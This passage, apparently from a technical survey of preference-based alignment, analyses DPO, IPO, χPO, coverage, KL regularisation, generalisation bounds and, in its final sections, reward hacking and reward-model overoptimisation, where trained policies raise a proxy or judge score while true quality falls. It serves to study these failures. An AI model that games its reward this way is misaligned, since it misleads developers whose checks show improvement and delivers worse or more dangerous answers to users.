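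At β = 0.5, this is zero when the policy has multiplied the odds of the winner against the loser by e, about 2.7. Increasing the odds further raises the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, IPO has exactly one optimum if the data-gathering distribution covers the same responses as π_ref.

The IPO optimum differs from the π* of the original objective. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that it depends on the sampling distribution as well as the reference policy, since a response's win rate depends on its opponents. IPO also limits how far training can suppress a response. Win rates differ by at most 1, so the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 0.5. In the four-response example, with opponents drawn from π_ref, the IPO optimum gives the dangerous answer, D, about once in 270 times, compared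 with about once in 820,000 under π*. The two values of β are not directly comparable, because IPO's β divides a win rate and the original objective's divides a reward. A smaller β in IPO would suppress D further. IPO does not solve the problem of a restricted policy class either. In Gopalan and colleagues' case with counts of 5, 5 and 50, it also lowered the average reward, to 0.969.

### Preferred responses can become less likely

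The DPO loss depends on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, so both probabilities can fall as long as the loser's falls faster. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism of IPO, whose loss keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities near the reference ratio without keeping either probability near its reference value.

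Suppose the four-response dataset contains only wins of A over B, and training cuts A's probability from 0.30 to 0.03 and B's from 0.50 to 0.0005. At β = 0.5, the margin rises to 2.3 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.095, as they might in successful training, even though A, the correct answer, is now only a tenth as likely as before. C and D, the flattering falsehood and the dangerous answer, now hold 97% of the probability, although no rater compared either of them with anything.

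If enough comparisons connected C and D to the other two responses, the exact minimum would rule this out. Real datasets often have one pair per prompt, so nearly all possible responses appear in no comparison, and their probabilities depend on how the network generalises. Gopalan and colleagues cite work by Pal, Razin and others showing that a single gradient step on the DPO loss can lower the probability of the preferred response, an effect called likelihood displacement. In the three-response case, the probability of the best response still drops from 33% to 21% at the exact minimum, while that of the second-best rises.

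In safety training, a falling loss or a high rate of correctly ranked pairs is therefore weak evidence about what the model will say. A developer would also have to track the absolute probabilities of the preferred responses and sample from the trained policy to see which other responses became more likely.

### Does the equivalence depend on the reference policy?

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim to have found another premise. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if π* gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one on every pair in the data. Otherwise, they say, DPO optimises for relative advantage over the reference policy, while RLHF optimises for absolute alignment with human preferences.

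The derivation of DPO does not need this condition. It uses the formula for π*, which holds for any reference policy that gives every response some probability, and nowhere does it use the fact that one response is more likely than the other. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, had already written the optimum of both methods as a single expression. If a fraction α of raters prefer y_w, then

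π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] · [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, α/(1 − α) equals e raised to the reward gap. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.5, the last factor is e², or about 7.4. If the reference policy is 10 times as likely to produce the rejected response as y_w, π* is still about 1.35 times as likely to produce it. Perfect RLHF and perfect DPO both reach this result. DPO's average loss on the pair is then 0.582, the lowest possible when raters prefer y_w 73% of the time. Lowering β to 0.25 would raise the factor to about 55 and make y_w the more likely response under both methods.

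So the condition that Yang and colleagues identify determines whether π* ranks the preferred response first, but does not affect whether DPO's ideal minimum is π*. They accept that RLHF also favours the rejected response in these cases, and call this the right balance between reward and KL penalty. The same reasoning applies to DPO. Their result is still a useful warning that π* can favour the worse answer even when the rewards are right, as it did when the reference policy rarely gave the correct answer.

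Chen and colleagues used a validation set with several raters per pair to estimate how often a perfectly optimised model would rank the preferred response first. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, the estimate was between 90% and 100% of pairs, depending on β, with a median of 99%. The actual model did so on 42%. Llama 2 7B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, had the same ideal median and scored 40%. Longer responses have lower total probabilities, which distorts these figures, but adjusting for length raised the results only to 54% and 53%. The formula for the ideal figures also treats any unanimous vote as certainty, so those figures are probably too high. Even so, most of the shortfall seems to come from the models being far from π*, and only a little from π* ranking pairs wrongly.

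Yang and colleagues make a separate, better-supported claim about training, that DPO's gradient becomes too weak to correct a bad ranking. The gradient is not weak at the start, contrary to what they suggest, because the weight on a pair is σ(−m) and m starts at 0 whatever the reference policy prefers. But it weakens during training. At β = 0.5, a pair that starts at 10 to 1 against the preferred response has a weight of 0.24 by the time the policy gives both responses equal probability. For a pair that starts at a million to one, the weight at that point is 0.001. Such ratios are not unusual for long responses, because differences in log-probability add up over hundreds of tokens.

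Weak gradients slow training but do not create a stationary point. If every label favours y_w, the loss keeps falling after the two responses become equally likely, so enough training would reverse the ranking. If the labels are mixed in the Bradley–Terry proportions, the average gradient can reach zero while the rejected response is still more likely, but the policy has then reached π*. Real runs end long before either limit, and Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reversed a pair that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Stopping early helps keep the margins of singly labelled pairs from growing without limit, but it also leaves more of the reference policy's errors in place.

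As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which subtracts an extra amount from each margin, so the policy must favour the preferred response more strongly to reach the same loss. They prove that, when this amount is set large enough, the optimum ranks the preferred response first on every pair in the dataset. π* lacks this guarantee, and CPO obtains it by changing the objective, so the new optimum no longer maximises J. If a pair is mislabelled, the optimum is guaranteed to rank the worse response first. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 32.6% of comparisons after CPO, 28.9% after DPO and 26.9% after IPO.

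## How close do finite data and real training come to the optimum?

A trained model can miss π* in two ways. The first is statistical error: the number of comparisons is finite, so even the policy that fits them best may differ from π*. The second is optimisation error, which occurs when training doesn't find that best fit. The known bounds on statistical error are far too loose to guarantee that it is small for a network of realistic size, and experiments suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning ends well short of the optimum.

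### Coverage

A reward model learns from responses that somebody collected, often by sampling from π_ref. It has plenty of evidence about responses that π_ref gives often and little about the rest. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses that hardly appear in the data. Coverage means how well the data represent the responses that a given policy would produce. Theorists measure it with a coverage coefficient:

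C(π) = the average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over responses y drawn from π.

The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and higher for every other policy. In the four-response example, the reference policy gives the correct answer, A, 30% of the time and the dangerous answer, D, 1% of the time. A policy that always answers A has a coefficient of 1/0.30, or about 3.3, and one that always answers D has a coefficient of 100. The coefficient for π* at β = 0.5 is 2.2.

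When the policy changes, a reward model's root-mean-square error can grow by at most a factor of the square root of the new policy's coefficient. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 1 on D and right on the other three responses. Its root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses is 0.1, because D is rare. For a policy that always answers D, which has a coefficient of 100, the error is 1, larger by the maximum factor of √100 = 10.

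For some methods, the number of comparisons needed for a guarantee depends only on the coefficient of the policy they are meant to match, while for others it depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the network can represent. In the example, the relevant coefficient is 3.3 for a method of the first kind meant to match "always A", and 100 for a method of the second kind. The difference is much greater for real language models. If each token of a 30-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about one in a billion, and a policy that always gives that response has a coefficient of about a billion.

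The worst case matters for any method that simply maximises the learned reward, because it may end up at the policy the reward model overrates most. To avoid this, a method can be pessimistic, meaning it lowers the estimated reward of responses that there is little data on.

### Why the KL penalty is too weak

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from leaving the region where the data are, grows too slowly to serve as a form of pessimism. A policy that always gives the same response, one with probability p under π_ref, has a coverage coefficient of 1/p but a KL divergence of only ln(1/p). The mismatch can be worse for a policy that gives a rare response only occasionally. If a policy gives a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like π_ref, its KL divergence is only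 0.08 nats, but its coverage coefficient is 101.

Their illustration has four possible responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a default response half of the time, gives each of two long shots with probability 1/(2n), and otherwise gives a worthless response. The default has a reward of 0.5. One long shot has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, but the learner isn't told which. With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither long shot appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. If it does, the KL-regularised optimum for that reward function at β = 0.05 gives the long shot with a reward of 0 96% of the time. Its average reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy and 0.5 for always giving the default.

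A larger β prevents the failure in this case. At β = 0.15, the same wrong reward produces a policy that gives the default 94% of the time. But Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which DPO falls well short at every value of β.

Their remedy is χ²-preference optimisation, or χPO, which changes DPO's link function, the function that turns a probability ratio into an implicit reward. If z is the ratio π/π_ref, DPO uses β · ln z and χPO uses β · (z + ln z). (χPO also caps the size of each margin.) The additional z corresponds to a second penalty in the objective, which becomes

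average reward − β · (C(π) − 1)/2 − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

So χPO penalises poor coverage directly. The middle term is β times the χ² divergence, which gives the method its name. The KL term remains because it keeps every probability above zero, so that a DPO-style loss still works.

With rewards between 0 and R_max, the χPO optimum can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R_max/β, compared with e^(R_max/β) under the KL penalty alone. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are 21 and 485 million. In the example with n = 1,000, the χPO optimum for the same wrong reward gives the default more than 99% of the time and the worthless long shot 0.5% of the time.

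This caution makes the policy worse when the reward is right. In the earlier four-response example, with the true rewards and β = 0.5, the χPO optimum gives the correct answer 57% of the time, compared with 81% under π*. It gives the dangerous answer about one time in 170,000, compared with one in 820,000 under π*.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average reward of the χPO policy falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most a constant times

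V_max · e^(2·R_max) · √(C · ln(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class, such as those the network can represent. R_max is the range of the raters' hidden reward. V_max bounds the differences between implicit rewards and can be as small as 2·R_max. The theorem holds if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the compared responses come from π_ref, the class contains the χPO optimum, the developer has tuned β to C, and training finds the exact best fit. The corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class.

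If R_max = 1, V_max = 2, C = 10 and the target error is 0.1, solving for n and ignoring the constant gives about 218,000 · ln(|Π|/δ) comparisons. When δ is 1%, a class with ln(|Π|/δ) = 20 has about 5 million policies. That is a tiny class, since 22 on–off switches could specify roughly as many. The table starts from that class and changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
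| Tiny class, as above | 4.4 million |
| Same, but β chosen without knowing C | 44 million |
| Same, but rewards span 5 points instead of 1 | 970 trillion |
| All settings of a billion 16-bit parameters | 2,400 trillion |

The last figure, about 2 × 10^15, is roughly 300,000 comparisons for every person alive. With 33,000 independent comparisons, the number of prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data, the bound for the tiny class is 1.15. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1, and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible outcome. For the billion-parameter network, even a million comparisons would give a bound of nearly 5,000.

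We can still learn from the form of a vacuous bound. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and if C doubles, reaching the same error takes twice as many. So a developer may gain more by collecting comparisons on the kinds of response the final policy will give than by collecting more of the old kind. The exponential dependence on R_max comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When one response almost always wins, each further label gives very little information about the size of the reward gap. The contrast with DPO also shows that the change of penalty replaces the worst coverage in the class with the coverage of one good policy.

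We can't use the bound to show that a particular model is close to the optimum, though. It gives a sufficient amount of data, and much less may be enough in practice. Counting parameter settings is also crude, because many settings produce almost the same policy and training reaches only a few of them. A sharper count could reduce the required amount of data, but the reduction would have to be by a factor of billions to match the size of real preference datasets.

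Experiments give better evidence that χPO helps. Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4o judge the summaries against a baseline. At β = 0.05, after one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of the time and DPO 55.8%, which is no real difference. After four passes both had got worse, but χPO fell less, to 48.0% compared with 38.0% for DPO. At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate was 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO's stayed between 50% and 53%.

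The guarantee also holds only if raters have a hidden reward, which people with circular preferences do not. For such raters, Huang and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. They prove that good coverage of that policy is no longer enough. In their counterexample, the policy never gives a response more than twice as often as the reference policy does. Only two preference patterns are possible, and the learner is given both. Yet every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 under one of the patterns, however many comparisons it uses. The data also have to cover the responses that might beat the policy.

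### Errors that more data do not remove

In real RLHF, developers train the reward model on one set of responses and use it on another. They also estimate the KL penalty by averaging ln(π/π_ref) over sampled responses. A few extreme values can make this average very noisy, so developers often clip each value at some threshold τ. If a response has a log-ratio of 50 and τ is 10, the penalty counts it as 10.

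Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the value of J that a developer measures for a policy and its value under the target reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is the sum of three errors:

- Sampling error, from using n prompts with K responses each: (1 + 2βτ) · [√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nK))].
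- Reward-shift error: √C times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the distribution it was trained on.
- Clipping error: β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log-ratios.

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 prompts with four responses each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and 95% confidence. The sampling error is then at most 0.044. If C is 10 and the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1, the reward-shift error is up to 0.32. If 4.4% of responses exceed the threshold, by 20 nats on average, the clipping error is up to 0.044. With unlimited prompts, the sampling error would vanish, but the bound would still be 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of that comes from the reward model's error against the target reward, which developers usually can't measure from comparisons alone.

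The 4.4% figure comes from a rule in the same paper. Raising τ increases the sampling error but reduces the clipping error, and the total is lowest when the share of clipped responses is twice the term in square brackets. The recommended share therefore falls as the number of prompts grows. The proof assumes τ is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a developer who sets τ from the same sample, for whom the rule is only a rule of thumb.

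Tang and colleagues' bound is much less sensitive to network size than the χPO bound, because it concerns a finished policy. The χPO bound has to hold for every policy that training might have produced, so for a billion parameters ln(|Π|) is about 11 billion. If a developer evaluates 100 saved versions of a model and picks the best, Tang and colleagues' bound has to hold only for those 100. This adds ln 100, or 4.6, where the χPO bound has ln(|Π|), and raises the sampling error from 0.044 to 0.066. A developer can therefore measure J under the learned reward quite precisely with a practical number of prompts, but it is much harder to tell how far that reward is from the target.

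Could the developer fix this by collecting new feedback as the policy changes? Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, analyse a learner that receives a noisy score after every response and updates its policy each time. They allow for a reward class that does not contain the right function. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best function in the class. After T rounds, the average shortfall on J is at most a constant times

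(1/β) · [d · ln(N·T/δ) / T + ζ²],

where N is the number of functions in the class and d measures how hard the class is to explore. The first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided that d grows slowly, but the second does not. Ignoring the constant, with ζ = 0.1 the guarantee never gets below 0.02 at β = 0.5, or 0.2 at β = 0.05.

This is a limit on the guarantee, and the learner may do better. But the theorem's premise is demanding, because ζ has to cover the error on every response, including ones nobody has scored. The algorithm also takes ζ as an input, and Hong and colleagues suggest running it with a range of guesses if ζ is unknown. They leave open the case where reward errors are occasionally enormous.

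### Learning a reward first can be the wrong plan

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) show in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that the usual plan of learning a reward and then optimising it can fail on problems that another strategy solves. In their setting, every response is either acceptable or not, and the reference policy gives an acceptable one with at least some fixed probability. The learner sees labelled responses to training prompts, then has to pick an acceptable response to a new prompt from several sampled candidates.

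One of their examples can be described in terms of length. Suppose a response is acceptable if it is within a length limit that varies from prompt to prompt without any pattern. Half of the time, the reference policy gives a response exactly at the limit, and the other half, one that is a sentence too long. The learner cannot infer a new prompt's limit from training data, so any yes-or-no reward function it chooses in advance misjudges at least half of these responses on average, however much data it had. But choosing the shortest candidate always gives an acceptable response if there is one among the candidates.

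The result covers only yes-or-no rewards. A numerical score that falls with length would solve this example, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a numerical reward first can always work. Most RLHF uses numerical rewards, but yes-or-no rewards are common in training on mathematics and code, where a program checks whether an answer is correct.

Pessimism, which scores each candidate by its worst case, can also fail. Suppose the data leave two reward functions possible, and one candidate is acceptable only under the first and the other only under the second. Pessimism then rejects both candidates, although one of them must be acceptable.

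Hanneke and colleagues instead train a comparator on pairs in which exactly one response is acceptable. For a new prompt, the comparator judges every pair of candidates, and the learner returns the candidate with the most wins. If the comparator always picks the acceptable response over the unacceptable one, the winner is acceptable whenever at least one candidate is. If the reference policy gives an acceptable response 10% of the time, 53 candidates are enough to include an acceptable one with a probability of at least 99.5%.

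They also prove that some method can succeed with finite data exactly when the alignment dimension of the class of reward functions is finite, and in that case the tournament works with enough data. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list of prompts, each with two responses, on which the class can fit any choice of winners. This means that however one winner is chosen from each pair, some reward function in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers.

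### Does reinforcement learning reach the optimum?

The results above concern what the data allow. The theorem for χPO, for instance, assumes that training finds the best fit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how close real methods come to π* when the reward is given. They used their formula for the gain in reward to compute the frontier, the highest average reward that any policy can reach at each KL divergence from the starting model. They estimated it from 10,000 samples per prompt from that model, with β between 0.01 and 10.

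They used the same tasks as before, starting from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model for summarisation and from Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mistral-7B, for safety. They compared three methods. Best-of-N samples N responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so it needs no training but must generate N responses for each answer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, change the model itself.

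Best-of-N was on or close to the frontier for every N from 1 to 10,000. PPO and GRPO were well below it at every KL divergence tested and achieved only a fraction of the gain, although the team searched over many settings and reported the best run of each. By the shortfall formula for J, a policy that has the same KL divergence as π* for β = 0.1 but earns 0.5 less reward is 5 nats away from π*.

Best-of-N also does well in the four-response example with the true rewards. With N = 4, it gives the correct answer 76% of the time and gains 0.688 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.52 nats. No policy at that divergence can gain more than 0.694. But closeness to the frontier is a poor guide to rare harms. Best-of-4 gives the dangerous answer, D, only if all four samples are D, which happens once in 100 million responses, while the policy on the frontier gives D about once in 340,000.

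The experiment's main limitation is that it measured only the proxy reward that the methods were optimising. Also, the frontier at large KL divergences is an estimate from 10,000 samples, so it can't show rewards higher than the best of them. Best-of-10,000 will reach nearly the same reward, so some of the agreement at that end comes from how the frontier was estimated. The models were small by current standards, and the team left out DPO because it has no explicit reward model.

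### Accurate rewards can still teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason reinforcement learning could fall so far short: the reward model may give nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to produce. PPO, GRPO and similar policy-gradient methods raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. If all the likely responses score about the same, these methods have almost no basis for favoring one over another.

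The four-response example shows the effect for a policy with one adjustable number (a logit) for each response. At the start of training, the push on a response's logit is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. For A this is 0.30 · (2 − 1.07), or 0.28. Suppose a reward model instead scores A, B and C at 2, 1.99 and 1.98, and D at −3. It ranks every pair correctly and its scores have the same range as before, but the push on A is 0.018, about a sixteenth as strong.

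Those scores also change the optimum. At β = 0.5, the new π* gives the correct answer 31% of the time and the flattering falsehood, C, 19% of the time, almost the same as before training. So even the exact solution can be poor when the ranking is perfect. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so with N = 4 it still gives the correct answer 76% of the time.

Razin and colleagues measure the problem by reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses drawn from the current policy. They prove a lower bound on the time policy gradient takes to raise average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the initial variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the bound by 10. It applies to the true reward as well as to the proxy reward. The proof shows that when the initial variance is small, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as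 the gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins.

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly but give the likely ones nearly equal scores, and training with it can then take arbitrarily long. Training can be fast with a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong but scores one good response much higher than all the rest. This comparison assumes a policy with a separate logit for every response. All the proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

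Experiments support the main idea. Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with a policy-gradient method called RLOO, using a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They compared five learned reward models, ArmoRM itself, and a version of ArmoRM with the same rankings but scores closer together, after putting all the rewards on the same scale. After one epoch (a pass through the training prompts), initial reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the ArmoRM score. Accuracy on the model's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in the ArmoRM score. But these correlations cover only six reward models, the five learned ones and the modified ArmoRM, so the exact figures don't mean much.

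The squeezed version ranked every pair correctly, but it raised the stand-in reward much more slowly than learned models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, one learned model did better than training on ArmoRM directly. That advantage disappeared with longer training, as the stand-in reward levelled off earlier with a learned reward model and could start to fall. So a reward model that speeds up early training can also lead the policy to the model's mistakes sooner.

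The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained, because reward variance depends on which responses that policy is likely to give. In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models. One reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so those gains didn't carry over to the stand-in reward. Which of the other three worked best depended on the starting policy, and it was not always the most accurate one.

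## What happens when the learned reward is wrong?

If the reward is wrong, exact optimisation can leave users worse off than no training would. In the four-response example, suppose the reward model scores the flattering falsehood, C, at 3 instead of 0 and gets the other three responses right. At β = 0.5, the exact optimum for this proxy gives C 79% of the time and the correct answer, A, 17% of the time. Average proxy reward rises from 1.64 under the reference policy to 2.75, but average true reward falls from 1.07 to 0.38. Training on the true rewards would have raised average true reward to 1.80. A safety test that counted only dangerous answers would show an improvement, because the dangerous answer, D, falls from 1 answer in 100 to about 1 in 3.9 million.

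### Errors inside the exponential

Let ε(y) be the proxy reward of a response minus its true reward. Substituting r + ε into the closed form gives the optimum for the proxy:

π_proxy(y) = π*(y) · exp(ε(y)/β) / E*[exp(ε/β)],

where π* is the optimum for the true reward r, and E* is an average over responses from π*. The error of 3 on C multiplies its weight by e⁶, or about 403. C had a probability of only 0.94% under π*, but the larger weight raises the total from 1 to 4.77, and C now makes up 79% of it. A genuine advantage of 3 would have had exactly the same effect. Halving β to 0.25 would raise the factor from 403 to about 163,000.

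Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the exact amount of true reward lost. An equivalent form of their result is

loss = −Cov*(r, exp(ε/β)) / E*[exp(ε/β)],

with the covariance again taken over responses from π*. The loss is large when the overrated responses are bad ones, and in the example it is 1.42. If ε is the same for every response, the loss is zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-N, which a constant error cannot affect because it leaves the ranking alone. Some errors that do vary are also harmless. Scoring D at −6 instead of −3 is an error of 3 too, but it changes average true reward by less than 0.00001.

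An error like the one on C can arise even when every label is right. Suppose raters compare A only with B, and C only with D. Adding 3 to the scores of both C and D changes no predicted choice within these pairs, so a reward model that scores the four responses at 2, 1, 3 and 0 fits the data perfectly. The optimum then gives C 79% of the time, as before, and D about once in 9,700 answers instead of once in 820,000. Such data put no limit on the size of the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that real datasets can have this gap, for example when annotators compare helpful answers with each other and refusals with each other, but never a helpful answer with a refusal. The researchers call for feedback that records how strongly raters prefer a response, although comparisons across the two groups would also fix this case.

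### How small does the error have to be?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss:

loss ≤ (W/β) · (standard deviation of the true reward) · (root-mean-square error of the proxy),

where both statistics are for responses from the reference policy. If all rewards lie between −B and B, W is at most e^(2B/β). It is also at most 1 divided by the reference probability of the rarest response.

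In the example, the standard deviation is 0.80 and the root-mean-square error is 1.31. With B = 3, the first value of W limits the loss to 342,000, and the second, W = 100, limits it to 210. True rewards range from −3 to 2, so no policy could lose more than 5, and neither limit rules anything out. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 with W = 100, the proxy's root-mean-square error would have to be below about 0.0006. For a real language model, whose rarest response is far rarer than 1 in 100, the error would have to be much smaller still.

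Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if a reward model's expected error on test data is low enough, the trained policy cannot fall far short of the best one. But they also prove that for any fixed level of test error, however low, there are realistic data distributions under which the policy can fall far short. They call this an error–regret mismatch and show that it can persist with the kind of regularisation that RLHF uses.

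A fifth response, E, shows how both results can hold. Suppose the reference policy gives E once in a million answers, E's true reward is −3, and the proxy scores E at 10 but scores the other four responses correctly. The proxy's average error on the reference policy's answers is 0.000013. At β = 0.5, the optimum gives E 96% of the time, and the average true reward is −2.81. An average error below 0.000001 would have ruled this out, because the error on E would then be below 1. So "low enough" depends on the probability of the rarest response that matters. A developer can't establish by ordinary testing that the error is low enough, because a test on 10,000 responses from the reference policy would miss E 99% of the time.

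### Proxies that nothing can hack

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines which proxies are safe to optimise however hard the training pushes. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward. The paper proves that when every policy is allowed, a pair is unhackable in only two cases: one of the rewards treats all policies as equally good, or the two rewards rank all policies identically.

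A proxy can rank every response correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose the proxy scores the bland answer, B, at 1.5 instead of 1 and makes no other error, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged. Compare a policy that always answers B with one that answers A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. The second policy has a higher average true reward (1.2 against 1) but a lower average proxy reward (1.2 against 1.5). This can happen because average reward is a weighted sum of the policy's probabilities, so exactly half of all possible directions of small change increase it. Unless the same half increases both rewards, some direction raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. This argument works in any region of policy space, however small, so it still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

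The results are more encouraging for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans or ignores each of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. They prove that every finite list has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by excluding lists where all the policies lie on a single line between two extremes. But the theorem doesn't help anyone find such a proxy unless they already know the true reward.

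A proxy is hackable if a harmful change exists, even if training never makes that change. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a milder one from Laidlaw and others, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. By this definition, a proxy that overrates B by 0.5 is not hackable, since A still scores highest, but one that overrates C by 3 is.

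### The rise and fall of true reward

Overrating C lowers true reward almost from the start, because C is already a common answer. When the proxy misscores a rare response, true reward can first rise and then fall. The next table shows the exact optimum at several values of β when the proxy scores D at 3 instead of −3 and scores the other responses correctly.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward | Share of D |
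|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.61 | 1.31 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 2.67 | 2.63 | −1.20 | 64% |

This proxy has a correlation of 0.70 with the true reward under the reference policy, so it would look good in an evaluation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a similar example with three responses. The proxy there favours the lowest-quality response, which has a reference probability of 2%. In the table, average true reward is highest near β = 1, but even stopping there would make the dangerous answer five times as common as before training.

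Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this curve. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the "gold" reward. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against each proxy. With more optimisation, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

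With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward was close to

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N, and
- d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. The first formula came from runs with N up to 1,000 and correctly predicted results up to 60,000. By these formulas, the entire gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-N, or about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

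Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of random error alone. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed. The true reward then rises by a fixed fraction of any gain in the proxy (one half if the variances are equal), so it rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The result can differ if the noise has heavier tails. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall they observed to the proxy's failures on responses unlike those it was trained on. Their gold reward is itself a model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what developers want.

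DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods overoptimise too. The formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods' results well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold reward.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, studied rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Scoring a random subset of the criteria at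 each step reduced that fall to 16.4 points. Late in training, the training reward was about 98% on medicine and 95% on science, so a developer who watched only that reward would not have seen the decline.

How far can a developer safely optimise with a given amount of data? In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive a limit on the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K:

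gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.001, 33,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.9σ, and 330,000 allow at most 3.6σ. Moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the limit once K exceeds about ln(1 + 2pM), which is 4.2 nats for 33,000 comparisons.

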